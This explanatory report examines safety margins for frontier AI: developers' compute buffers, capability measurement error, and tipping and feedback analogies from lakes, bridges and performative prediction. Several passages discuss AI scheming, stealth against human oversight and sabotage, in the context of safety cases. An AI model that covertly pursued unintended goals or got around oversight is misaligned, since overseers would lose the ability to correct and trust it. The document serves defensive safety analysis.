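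The formula also assumes that growth is spread evenly over the year, which describes successive models better than a single training run. A 100-day run at a constant rate does a quarter of its work by day 25, so its last fourfold increase takes 75 days. The last factor of 1.5, which Anthropic's first policy left for running the tests, takes about 33 days. In a later version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month, which would have left almost no time to spare.

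### Whether dangerous capability rises smoothly

To set a warning test at one-sixth of the effective compute at which models become dangerous, a developer has to predict what a model with six times the effective compute could do. Such predictions are feasible only if dangerous capabilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute.

There is some evidence that AI capabilities improve predictably with scale. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it reported that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from models trained with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In October 2024, reviewing the first year of its policy, Anthropic wrote that capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale.

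*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks, including some arithmetic problems, on which smaller models did little better than chance and larger ones suddenly did much better. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A test that credits only completely correct answers can make steady improvement look sudden.

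For example, suppose a model must get all 50 steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes the task about 0.5% of the time. If its success rate at each step rises to 99%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Someone who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden jump from almost no success, while someone who measured individual steps would see a gradual rise and might predict the jump.

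Schaeffer and colleagues' reply therefore helps developers that know which steps to measure. The leap can still be dangerous, because a cyberattack may also need every step to succeed, so the danger could rise steeply even while the underlying skills improve gradually. A sixfold compute buffer would be generous if raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 99% took 100 times as much compute, but inadequate if it took only three times as much.

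Capability can also rise while training compute stays the same. Anthropic's teams informally estimated a chance of about 30% that Claude 3 Opus, released in 2024, would trigger the warning test for autonomous replication after three more months of work on getting the best performance out of it, with no additional pretraining (the main, most expensive stage of training). Anthropic's 2025 policy measured this sort of progress in calendar time because the company had no better metric.

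### When the yardstick fails

Even if capability grows smoothly, a developer needs to know how capable its current model is. One widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, and did not regard them as robust.

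The highest reading is at least 24 times the lowest. If a policy had set the dangerous level at 100 hours, the lowest reading would have placed the model below that level by a factor of nearly nine, and the highest would have placed it far above. A developer could widen its buffer to allow for an error of this size, but a warning test set at 1/24 of the dangerous level might trigger for models that pose little risk.

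Time horizons and effective compute are different scales, so one cannot simply subtract METR's uncertainty from a sixfold compute buffer. On either scale, though, a buffer is useful only if it is considerably larger than the error in measuring the model, just as a nuclear plant needs margins larger than the error of its instruments.

Tests of AI models are also more likely to underestimate a model's capabilities than to overestimate them, which makes the safety margin look wider than it is. A model may fail a test because the testers gave it poor instructions, or because its safety training made it refuse a dangerous task that it could have carried out. Anthropic acknowledged in its first policy that nobody could establish a true upper bound on what a model can do.

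### From fixed numbers to written arguments

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its policy took effect. It explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict precisely how large a buffer should be. It kept the fourfold step but extended the time limit from three months to six, because quarterly deadlines had led its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

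In a record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it had already fallen short of its own rule during the first year. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. In one domain, the tests had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and Anthropic had relied instead on observation and rough predictions. It considered the risk minimal, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary in future.

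Instead of keeping the buffer, Anthropic required its staff to show that a model was unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold unless there were surprising advances in widely available methods for improving it. They also had to forecast informally how much the results might improve before the next round of tests. If they couldn't make the case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. A clear advantage over a fixed buffer is that uncertainty counts against the developer. The weakness is that people in the company decide when the argument is good enough, without a numerical limit to hold themselves to.

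That judgement became harder as models improved. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would have liked. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model to avoid relying on those assessments alone.

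Later that month, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has no fixed compute step or numerical buffer. The company now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and adds an analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It also gave up its earlier promise to meet its safety standards regardless of what competitors did, a change related to the commercial pressures on safety margins.

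Anthropic has also had trouble defining the dangerous level. In February 2026, its threshold for automated research required a model to be able to compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic clarified the definition in April and revised it again in July, so that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was merely constant. It said that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". If a threshold is unclear, a developer cannot measure how far a model is from it, even with good measurements of the model.

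Google DeepMind has kept its warning tests, and later allowed itself to run them more often or change the alert threshold if rapid progress made the buffer inadequate. In its September 2025 revision of the framework, the company still described early-warning evaluations as "core" (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added a set of lower thresholds called Tracked Capability Levels. According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these prompt an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it reaches the critical level. They provide some of a buffer's early warning without requiring anyone to express the gap as a multiple of compute.

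OpenAI now uses several reference points. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes reports that assess whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A companion document, *Frontier Governance Framework*, uses compute thresholds set by law, though OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them. In 2026, OpenAI also required monitoring of certain training runs and tests for all models "of Sol capability or higher", which sets the threshold at the level of an existing model. Comparing two models on the same tests is easier than placing either on an absolute scale, but it doesn't show how far the reference model is from being dangerous.

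### Inability arguments

A buffer supports the argument that a model is safe because it is too weak to cause the harm and will remain so at least until the next test. Until 2025 this was the main reason to regard leading models as safe in the areas that developers tracked. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says that the models' limitations had so far given the company confidence that they were safe to deploy.

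An inability argument, if sound, applies even to conditions after release that nobody tested. A model that cannot plan a cyberattack cannot plan one for a careless or malicious user, however many users it has. The developer therefore doesn't have to predict how people will use the model.

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro applied this reasoning to scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. The argument runs roughly as follows:

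1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model would need to be good at stealth (getting around human oversight) and at situational awareness (reasoning about itself and the setting in which it runs).
2. The company's tests of these abilities are easier than causing such harm in a real deployment.
3. The model does not do well enough on the tests.
4. So it almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

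The second step contains the safety margin. If a model fails at something easier than the real task, it should also fail at the real task, and the greater the difference in difficulty, the safer the conclusion. Nobody expressed this margin as a number, and it depends on how well the testers understand what a scheming model would have to do to cause harm. If they have missed an easier route, the tests may be harder than the real task.

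The third step depends on which version of the system the testers examined. The external reviewers noted in April 2026 that the case left it unclear whether tools and memory counted as part of the model. A model that loses track of its plans during a test might do better if it could keep notes, and a model that cannot run programs might do better with a tool for running them. If the case covers only the language model without tools or memory, it may not hold for the system that employees use.

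Google DeepMind extended the argument to successor models within four months. If effective compute grew 15-fold a year, it would increase about 2.5-fold in four months, well within a sixfold buffer. But the original case rested on particular test results, so each successor needs its own results and a reason to believe that the tests are still easier than causing the harm. The time limit the reviewers asked for would be one kind of validity condition.

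Under Anthropic's current policy, a developer's case against sabotage by its models may at first be relatively simple and rely heavily on the models' limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case to draw on other evidence, such as restrictions on what the models can access, monitoring of their behavior, and signs that they are not inclined to deceive people. An argument from limited capabilities is attractive mainly because it depends much less than this other evidence on how people use the system, and the developer loses that advantage as its models become more dangerous.

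### Changes that leave capability the same

Effective compute and most of the tests built around it measure how capable a model is. The sixfold buffers estimated how far a model was from being able to cause a particular harm. They could help a developer decide whether to keep training, or whether a somewhat stronger successor would need new safeguards. How many people use a model, what they ask it to do, and how carefully they check its work can all change while its capability stays the same.

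Suppose the coding company from the earlier examples runs its agent on a model far below every threshold for dangerous capabilities. During the trial, the agent could only propose changes. A year later, the company lets it merge code into the product and gives it access to customer records. The model's effective compute hasn't grown, so a rule based on compute steps would not require a new test. A rule with a time limit might, but repeating the same capability tests would give much the same results.

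Anthropic's current policy partly accounts for changes in use by listing "capability or usage" thresholds. One of them concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act on their own and deceive. A model that already had that ability could cross the threshold because a company came to depend on it more. To measure the distance to that threshold, a developer would need to track reliance and access as well as capability, but there is no agreed scale for reliance or access on which to set a buffer.

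## How a system can change regime with little warning

Safety margins work best when a system gets worse gradually, because engineers can then notice the decline and measure how close the system is to failure. Some systems stay almost the same for a long time and then change abruptly. Ecologists have studied this pattern closely in shallow lakes, and a one-line equation reproduces it.

### Clear and turbid lakes

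In their natural condition, most shallow lakes probably have clear water and many underwater plants. Farms and towns add nutrients, which feed algae. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2001) reports that the extra nutrients often hardly affect the water's clarity until they pass a critical level. The lake then abruptly turns cloudy and most of the plants disappear.

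The plants help keep the water clear. They take up nutrients, hold the sediment in place and shelter tiny algae-eating crustaceans called *Daphnia* from fish. Clear water in turn lets the plants grow. In a turbid lake the plants cannot return, fish eat the exposed *Daphnia*, and fish searching for food stir up the mud. Each condition therefore sustains itself, and over a range of nutrient levels the same lake could be either clear or turbid. Ecologists call such conditions alternative stable states.

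A self-reinforcing loop doesn't always produce two stable states. In a model that Scheffer and colleagues describe, algae lose nutrients at a steady rate and regain some through recycling within the lake. Two stable states are possible only if, at some nutrient level, the loop gain is above one, meaning that additional nutrients in the algae increase recycling more than they increase loss. Deeper lakes may respond smoothly to the same pollution.

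### The simplest tipping model

The simplest model with this behaviour is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

The variable x is the state of the lake, with higher values meaning murkier water, and r stands for conditions such as the nutrient supply. Both are in arbitrary units. The left-hand side is the rate of change of x, so the lake's state stays constant where the right-hand side is zero. When r = 0, this happens at x = −1, 0 and 1. A small push away from −1 or 1 dies out, but a small push away from 0 grows. The lake can therefore stay clear at −1 or murky at 1, and 0 is the tipping boundary between them.

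If r rises slowly while the lake is clear, the clear state and the boundary move towards each other:

| Conditions (r) | Clear state | Tipping boundary | Shock needed to tip | Recovery rate | Variance compared with r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −0.21 | 0.67 | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | −0.34 | 0.45 | 0.86 | 2.3 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | −0.52 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 10.5 |

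At r = 0.3 the lake has moved only about a tenth of the original distance to the turbid state, but the shock needed to tip it has more than halved. The clear state and the boundary meet where the slope of the right-hand side, 1 − 3x², is zero, which gives x = −1/√3 (about −0.58) and r = 2/(3√3) (about 0.385). Above this value of r there is no clear state, and the lake moves to the turbid one, at an x of about 1.15. Someone who recorded only the water's clarity would have seen a drift of 0.42 followed by a jump of 1.73.

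### Two margins

The lake in this model has two safety margins. The distance in conditions is how much further r can rise before the clear state vanishes. The distance in state is how large a sudden change in x the lake can undergo, under present conditions, and still return to the clear state. At r = 0.3, these distances are 0.085 and 0.45.

Testing one margin does not measure the other. Suppose researchers raise r slowly in a sheltered lake and find the water stays clear up to r = 0.385. They might conclude that a lake at r = 0.3 has a factor of safety of about 1.3. But their test would not have revealed that a storm that raised x by 0.5 would tip that lake.

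Now suppose that they test shocks at r = 0 instead. The lake recovers from a shock of 0.5, and they find that it would take a shock of 1 to tip it, which looks like a factor of safety of two. But at r = 0.3, a shock of 0.5 is enough to tip it. Without a model of the lake, they also couldn't learn from any number of shocks at r = 0 that the clear state vanishes at r = 0.385.

According to Scheffer and colleagues, gradual changes in the surrounding farmland had made Lake Apopka in Florida more vulnerable to nutrients before a hurricane in 1947 wiped out its water plants and probably triggered its collapse. They observe that people tend to focus on the triggering event rather than the earlier loss of resilience. They recommend managing the slow changes, because land use and nutrient levels are much easier to predict and modify than hurricanes.

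For the coding company, the daily workload is a condition, and the backlog of unreviewed changes is part of the state. A trial that gradually raised the workload would not show how large a sudden backlog reviewers could clear, at 20 or 30 changes a day, without starting to skim. A low miss rate is weak evidence about either margin if the system behaves like the lake, where the visible state barely changes while both margins shrink.

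### Why restoring the conditions may not be enough

After the lake has turned turbid at r = 0.385, lowering r to 0.3 does not make it clear again, because the turbid state still exists, at 1.13. The lake is still turbid at r = 0. The turbid state vanishes and the water clears only when r falls to −0.385. This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis.

Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands followed this pattern. It lost much of its bottom vegetation in the late 1960s and early 1970s as phosphorus built up, and the plants returned only in the 1990s, after a long reduction in phosphorus. Scheffer and colleagues report that lakes generally recover at substantially lower nutrient levels than those at which they collapsed. A brief disturbance can sometimes restore a lake when better conditions alone cannot. In whole-lake experiments, temporarily removing most of the fish restored clear water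 permanently, provided nutrient levels were not too high.

Hysteresis would weaken a common safeguard, the option of returning to tested conditions. A safety case might allow the workload to rise above 20 changes a day on the understanding that the company can always return to 20 if the reviewers struggle. But reviewers who have learned to skim might keep skimming at 20, and repairing the faults they had let through might keep their queues long. The company might then need to cut the workload well below 20 or retrain its reviewers to restore the tested outcomes.

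### Critical slowing down

In the model, the danger may also be detectable before the shift, because the system recovers more slowly from small deviations as it approaches the tipping point. This is known as critical slowing down. Near the clear state, a small deviation shrinks at a rate of 3x² − 1, which falls from 2 at r = 0 to about 0.86 at r = 0.3. A deviation therefore takes 0.81 units of time to halve at r = 0.3, compared with 0.35 at r = 0.

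When recovery is slow, the effects of small random shocks accumulate. If the shocks have a constant strength σ, the variance of the state is approximately σ² divided by twice the recovery rate, so it rises 2.3-fold between r = 0 and r = 0.3. Successive measurements also become more alike. The correlation between measurements one unit of time apart (the autocorrelation) rises from 0.14 to 0.42.

*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes the ecologist C. S. Holling's distinction between two kinds of resilience. Engineering resilience is the speed at which a system returns to equilibrium, and ecological resilience is the size of the disturbance it can absorb. In the lake model, the two decline at almost the same rate, each losing a little over half its value by r = 0.3. An observer could therefore use small, harmless shocks to estimate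 how well the system could still withstand large ones, without knowing the equation or the value of r.

A system doesn't always recover more slowly as it gets closer to the boundary of its stable state. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes cite work on "critical speeding up", in which changing conditions move the stable state and its boundary closer together without flattening the slope between them. The system then recovers faster as it approaches the shift, and its variance and autocorrelation fall, so anyone looking for the usual signals would conclude that it was becoming safer.

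### A test on a whole lake

In *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), Carpenter, Cole and colleagues tested these signals by deliberately changing a lake's food web. At the start, small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, and there were only 39 adult largemouth bass to prey on them. The researchers added 12 more bass in July 2008 and 30 in June and July 2009. They left a nearby lake, where adult bass already dominated, undisturbed for comparison.

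The bass produced nearly 1,300 young in 2009, and the small fish declined. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and similar amounts of animal plankton and chlorophyll, a measure of algae. Sensors recorded chlorophyll every five minutes during the summers. In the altered lake, the variance of chlorophyll was high for most of the 2009 season, and in July 2009 its recovery rate was close to zero and its autocorrelation close to one. These signals appeared more than a year before the food web finished changing.

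The comparison lake makes it unlikely that weather caused the signals, but the food web was already reorganising when they appeared. *Examining the research methods of early warning signals in clinical psychology* points out that a transition itself raises variance and autocorrelation, so researchers can mistake a shift in progress for a warning of one to come. Carpenter and colleagues predicted signals during the transition and did not claim that the signals preceded it. They also did not test whether anyone could have reversed the shift after seeing the signals.

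The researchers also made detection easier by forcing the change slowly, measuring often and using a second lake for comparison. They warned that the signals might fail if conditions pushed a system across its threshold too quickly, or if measurements were poor. A company that expands an AI system's use within weeks, and measures missed faults only through occasional audits, would have neither the slow change nor the frequent measurements.

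### Shifts without a warning

Critical slowing down can be absent even when the data are excellent. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues distinguish three causes of tipping in *Tipping points in open systems* (2011). A slow change in conditions can make a stable state disappear or lose its stability, as in the lake model. Random shocks can push a system out of a state that is still stable, or conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. The last two causes require no loss of stability, so Ashwin and colleagues see no reason to expect methods based on slowing down to predict them.

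In the lake model, random shocks can tip the lake before the clear state vanishes. Suppose they make the state fluctuate around −1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 when r = 0. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for such problems, gives an average wait of about 1.2 million units of time before the lake tips. At r = 0.2, just over halfway to the value at which the clear state vanishes, the same shocks raise the standard deviation only to 0.12, but the average wait falls to about 350. The lake could then tip at any moment without r changing further.

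The speed of change alone can cause a shift. When changing conditions move a system's stable state, the system follows behind. In a simple model from Ashwin and colleagues, the system's lag equals the speed of the stable state divided by the recovery rate. If the recovery rate is 2 and the stable state moves at a speed of 1, the system lags by 0.5. If the system tips at a lag of 1, it can keep following at that speed. At a speed of 3, it would need to lag by 1.5, so it tips. The recovery rate is 2 throughout, so there is no slowing of recovery to detect.

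Ashwin and colleagues found the same effect in a basic model of the Earth's temperature. They moved its settings from one fixed set of values to another, and the model had a stable temperature at every point along the way. The temperature settled back to the stable value when the settings changed at a rate of 0.18 per year, but not when they changed at 0.19. Testing a system at the beginning and end of a planned change therefore cannot show that it will survive the change. The coding company might find that reviewers cope well with 20 changes a day and, given time to adjust, with 30, but not with an increase from 20 to 30 in a week.

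In the lake model, recovery slows because the system behaves like a ball in a smooth valley that gradually becomes shallower. Hastings and Wysham (2010) raised the more general objection that many ecological systems have no such smooth landscape, because of how nonlinear responses combine with environmental variability. Their simulations of several model ecosystems under slowly changing conditions showed shifts without the usual signals.

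More recent work has found that warnings can come late or not at all, even where a smooth tipping mechanism exists. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) examined models with several interacting variables and found that the usual signals may emerge only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) examined cases where one system affects another and found that sometimes there was a warning for the first but none for the second. Measurements of an AI model might likewise give little warning of a change in the people who check its work.

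### Warnings without a shift

Variance and autocorrelation can also rise when no shift is coming. If outside shocks become larger or last longer, a stable system can look as though it is recovering more slowly. *Ruelle--Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) lists this among the known failures of the method, along with warnings of changes that turn out to be gradual. The coding company's miss rate might fluctuate more just because its agent had started working on a wider range of projects.

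The signals have performed poorly in records of real ecosystems. A 2026 review, *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, reports that Burthe and colleagues tested them on long records of 55 groups of marine and freshwater organisms. Rising variance gave a correct warning in 9% of cases, gave a false alarm in 53% and missed a change in 38%. Autocorrelation did slightly better, with 13% correct warnings, 47% false alarms and 40% misses.

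The signals may perform badly partly because researchers have applied them to the wrong kind of change. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, analysed 18 records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes. They classified only four as critical transitions, the kind of shift that the lake model describes. Most of the signals did no better than guessing, even with the data processing that gave them the best chance of success.

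In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026), Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues separated the possible reasons why early warnings fail in honey bee colonies. They first showed that mathematical models of a colony have a tipping point with critical slowing down. They then simulated how much data an observer would need to detect it. With one year of data, no lasting signal reached statistical significance, however often they sampled. In a simulation of about 27 years, significant signals emerged only after about 1,600 days.

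Finally, Proverbio and colleagues examined temperatures from ten real hives, five of which collapsed after a mite infestation. Variance and autocorrelation often rose in the collapsing hives, but they rose in healthy ones too. The researchers scored each signal on how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. The average temperature, which requires no theory of tipping points, scored 0.66. Ten hives are too few to be conclusive, and temperature is an imprecise measure of a colony's strength. But a company would face similar problems if it tried to infer reviewers' attention from a few months of approval rates.

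### From lakes to AI systems

These findings come from ecosystems and mathematical models. None shows alternative stable states, hysteresis or critical slowing down in the use of an AI system, so applying the tipping model to the coding company is an analogy. Yu and colleagues found that approval rates rose, but this does not establish tipping, because the rise could be a gradual drift and nobody tested whether the earlier habits would return under the earlier conditions.

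Alternative stable states are hard to prove even in nature. Capon (2015) and a working group reviewed 135 papers on freshwater ecosystems whose titles or keywords suggested sudden change. They found little evidence of shifts between stable states, apart from some in shallow temperate lakes. Scheffer and colleagues caution that neither a large jump nor a self-reinforcing loop is enough proof. The strongest cases combine repeated shifts, studies of the feedback that maintains each state, and a model showing that this feedback could explain the data. A claim that human review of AI work has a tipping point should meet a similar standard.

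The analogy does justify the narrower conclusion that steady performance in a trial isn't enough reason to assume a system will behave the same way just outside the tested regime, because its margins can shrink while its performance stays steady. This gives no reason to think that any particular deployment is close to a tipping point. The coding company could check for shrinking margins by adding a one-day backlog at 20, 30 and 40 changes a day and measuring how long reviewers take to return to their usual miss rate. If they took much longer at 40, the company would have reason to doubt its estimate that they could cope with 60. Even if they recovered equally fast at all three, a sudden change before 60 would still be possible.

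## How use of a system changes the conditions it was tested under

In the lake model, nutrients build up for reasons unrelated to the lake, but an AI system can change its own operating conditions because people respond to its outputs. Whether a safety margin can absorb these changes depends on the loop gain, meaning how large a further change each change in conditions causes through the system's outputs and people's responses to them.

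### The loop-gain formula

Suppose that something outside the system pushes its conditions away from their tested value by the same amount, u, in every round. Suppose also that a fraction g of the existing deviation (the loop gain) comes back in the next round. Then

next deviation = g × present deviation + u

If the deviation starts at zero, it is u after one round, u + gu after two, and u + gu + g²u after three. If g is between 0 and 1, each new term is smaller than the one before, and the total approaches u/(1 − g).

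The table shows the results when u is 1 and the system fails once the deviation exceeds 5.

| Loop gain (g) | Deviation after 3 rounds | Deviation settles at | Is a margin of 5 enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.67 | Yes |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 2.44 | 5 | Only just |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 10 | No, it fails in round 7 |
| 1 | 3.00 | No limit | No, it fails in round 6 |
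| 1.1 | 3.31 | No limit | No, it fails in round 5 |

Whether a margin of 5 is enough depends on the gain. It is ample with a gain of 0.5, but only half of what the system needs with a gain of 0.9. If the gain is one or more, the deviation grows without limit and no margin is wide enough. A designer who considered only the outside disturbance would miss this and think that a margin of 5 was five times what the system needed.

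For gains between 0 and 1, a margin m is sufficient only if the gain g is less than 1 − u/m. Widening the margin therefore helps less and less. When u is 1, a margin of 5 allows gains below 0.8, a margin of 10 allows gains below 0.9, and a margin of 20 allows gains below 0.95. Relying on a margin to absorb feedback therefore also requires evidence that the gain is below a known value.

When the gain is negative, each deviation causes a correction in the opposite direction. At a gain of −0.5, this damping makes the deviation settle at 0.67, less than the disturbance alone would have caused. If the gain is below −1, however, each correction overshoots by more than the original error, and the system swings back and forth by growing amounts.

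### Measuring the gain

A company could estimate the gain by introducing a small deviation and measuring how large a deviation it causes the following month. Suppose the coding company gives randomly chosen teams four extra changes a day per reviewer for a month, then lets managers assign work as they like. If those teams receive three more changes a day per reviewer than the other teams in the following month, the gain is about 0.75.

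With a gain of 0.75, a new project that permanently added five changes a day would eventually raise the workload by 20, from 20 to 40. That is within the company's estimated limit of 60, but past the 35 at which reviewers might start to skim. The company would also need a precise estimate of the gain, because if the true value could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.85, the eventual increase could range from 14 to 33.

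The company could instead measure each link in the loop and multiply the results. If each extra change a day shortens the typical review by one minute, and each minute saved leads managers to assign 0.6 more changes a day, the gain is 0.6. This is easier to do in separate experiments, but it leaves out any link nobody thought of.

The length of the trial matters too. If each round takes a month, a three-month trial ends with a deviation of 2.44 at a gain of 0.8 and 2.71 at a gain of 0.9. Ordinary variation could easily hide this difference, although the margin holds at 0.8 and fails at 0.9. The formula also assumes a constant gain. If reviewers start to skim and approve changes faster, and managers respond by sending more, the gain will rise with the workload. A gain measured at 20 changes a day would then be too low for 40, much as a clear lake's response to shocks is a poor guide to how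 a lake closer to tipping would respond.

### The London Millennium Bridge

Engineers measured a dangerous loop gain on London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge across the Thames that opened on 10 June 2000. *Stabilising the London Millennium Bridge*, an Ingenia article by two engineers from the design firm Arup, reports that up to 2,000 people were on the bridge at once that day. When large groups crossed, it swayed sideways until many had trouble walking and held on to the balustrades. The bridge closed on 12 June.

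The designers of the Millennium Bridge had left plenty of margin for weight, and it could easily carry the crowd, as the economists Danielsson and Shin (2002) note in *Endogenous Risk*, a paper on financial crises that begins with the bridge. Two independent teams at Arup and a third at another firm had analysed the design. It exceeded every applicable code, according to *Introducing the Millennium Bridge*, which reproduces Arup's early findings, but the codes did not address sideways movement caused by walkers. A walker pushes sideways only about a tenth as hard as downwards, and engineers had assumed that the sideways pushes of many people walking at random would roughly cancel out.

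Arup then ran tests with crowds on the bridge, starting with 100 people in July 2000. It found that the average sideways force from one walker (F) was proportional to the bridge's sideways speed (V), so F = K × V, where K is a constant. Walkers pushed it in the direction it was already moving, so each one cancelled some of the bridge's damping, its natural tendency to stop swaying.

With N walkers on the bridge, the fraction of damping left is 1 − N/N_crit, where N_crit is the number of walkers that cancels all of it. Danielsson and Shin give the critical number in Arup's tests as 156. By that figure, 78 walkers would remove half the damping and 140 would remove about 90%. Yet the bridge's movement increased only slightly as the number rose to 156, then much faster when ten more people were added. The article in Ingenia concludes that a bridge's good performance below the critical number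 is no guide to its performance above it.

The ratio N/N_crit works like a loop gain. In their guide *Footbridge Design for Synchronous Lateral Excitation*, Low and Burnton, two other Arup engineers, use the term "criticality" for the energy that walkers put into the bridge divided by the energy that damping removes. When criticality is above one, the sway grows until people can no longer walk normally. Both energies increase with the square of the bridge's speed, so the ratio is the same however much the bridge is swaying, and an engineer can't work it out from the size of the sway alone. They add that the instability did not always start as soon as the number of people passed the limit. It sometimes seemed to need a trigger, such as wind, so a test with too many walkers might have gone well on a calm day.

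Arup considered stiffening the bridge until its natural frequencies were beyond the range that walkers can excite, but this would have required at least nine times the sideways stiffness. It instead raised the critical number by adding damping, mainly with 37 devices that work like shock absorbers.

To decide how much damping to add, the engineers needed to know how dense a crowd to expect. The peak density on opening day was about 1.3 to 1.5 people per square metre. Tests showed that the forces declined above about 1.8, because people packed that tightly have difficulty walking. Arup designed for 2 people per square metre, a margin of only about 10% above the density at which the forces were greatest. But this margin didn't depend on a forecast of how popular the bridge would be. In January 2002, before the bridge reopened, 2,000 volunteers walked across it, and Arup's *The Millennium Bridge*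 reports that the wobble was gone.

An AI company would need a similar upper limit on the gain of its own feedback loops, and this limit would be hard to set for loops that depend on people's trust in an agent.

### Whether the walkers had to fall into step

Arup believed that the sway grew because people found it more comfortable to walk in time with the bridge. Danielsson and Shin repeat this explanation, and it became a standard example of how a crowd can synchronise by accident. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, argue that this explanation reverses cause and effect.

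They reviewed reports of sideways swaying on about 30 bridges and found little evidence that people had walked in step. In what they consider the most definitive study, only about 20% of the crowd walked in time with the bridge. They explain how people who are out of step can still amplify the sway. If two walkers put their feet down at the same moment as mirror images of each other, their sideways forces cancel. But if the bridge then moves to the left, one walker's leg slants more and pushes harder sideways, while the other's becomes more upright and pushes less. On average, the difference between these forces pushes the bridge further left.

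Belykh and colleagues tested this idea with three mathematical models of walkers, including one in which the walkers could not synchronise. In every model, the bridge began to move heavily at about the point where the walkers had cancelled its damping. In the two models that allowed walkers to adjust their timing, they fell more into step only after the bridge had begun to sway strongly.

Both explanations predict a critical number of walkers, and extra damping fixed the bridge whichever is correct. But they have different implications for other bridges. If the sway required people to walk in step, a bridge that naturally swayed at 0.4 cycles a second would be safe, because few people would slow their steps by a factor of 2.5 to match it. Belykh and colleagues' models show that such a bridge could still become unstable. Arup's measurement of the gain on the tested bridge was more reliable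 than its explanation, but an engineer needs the right explanation to extrapolate to a different bridge.

People who use an AI system can change its operating conditions without coordinating. If each reviewer independently spends slightly less time on each change when an agent's recent work has been good, the reductions add up. A company that looked only for reviewers copying each other would miss this.

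### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers have analysed a similar loop, in which a model changes the data it later receives. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) gives the examples of traffic forecasts, which can lead drivers to take other roads, and crime forecasts, which can affect where police patrol. Perdomo and colleagues named the problem and gave it a mathematical framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020).

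A developer usually trains a model to make as few errors as possible on a fixed collection of data. Perdomo and colleagues let the data depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) is the distribution of data that the world produces once that model is in use. The performative risk is the model's average loss, or error, on this data:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

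A test before release measures the new model's loss on data from D(θ₀), where θ₀ is whatever was in use before. Even a very large test like this may not show how well the model will do on the data that results from its own release.

Developers often respond to changing data by retraining. They release a model, collect new data, find the best settings for that data, and release the updated model. Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. If the process reaches settings that are already the best for the data they produce, the model is performatively stable and further retraining doesn't change it.

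Retraining is sure to reach such a point if ε < γ/β, where:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the distribution can move when the model's settings change by one unit.
- β measures how strongly a shift in the data can pull on the settings during retraining.
- γ measures how steeply the loss rises as the settings move away from their best values. A high γ keeps the settings from moving far when the data shift.

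Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so this ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain. If ε is 0.4, β is 2 and γ is 1, the ratio is 0.8, and each round removes at least a fifth of the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining may never settle if any one of their assumptions fails. One assumption is that the loss has a single bowl-shaped minimum. This is not true of large neural networks, so the guarantee does not cover the language models behind current AI agents. Even for simpler models, a developer can calculate only β and γ from the loss function, because ε depends on how people will react.

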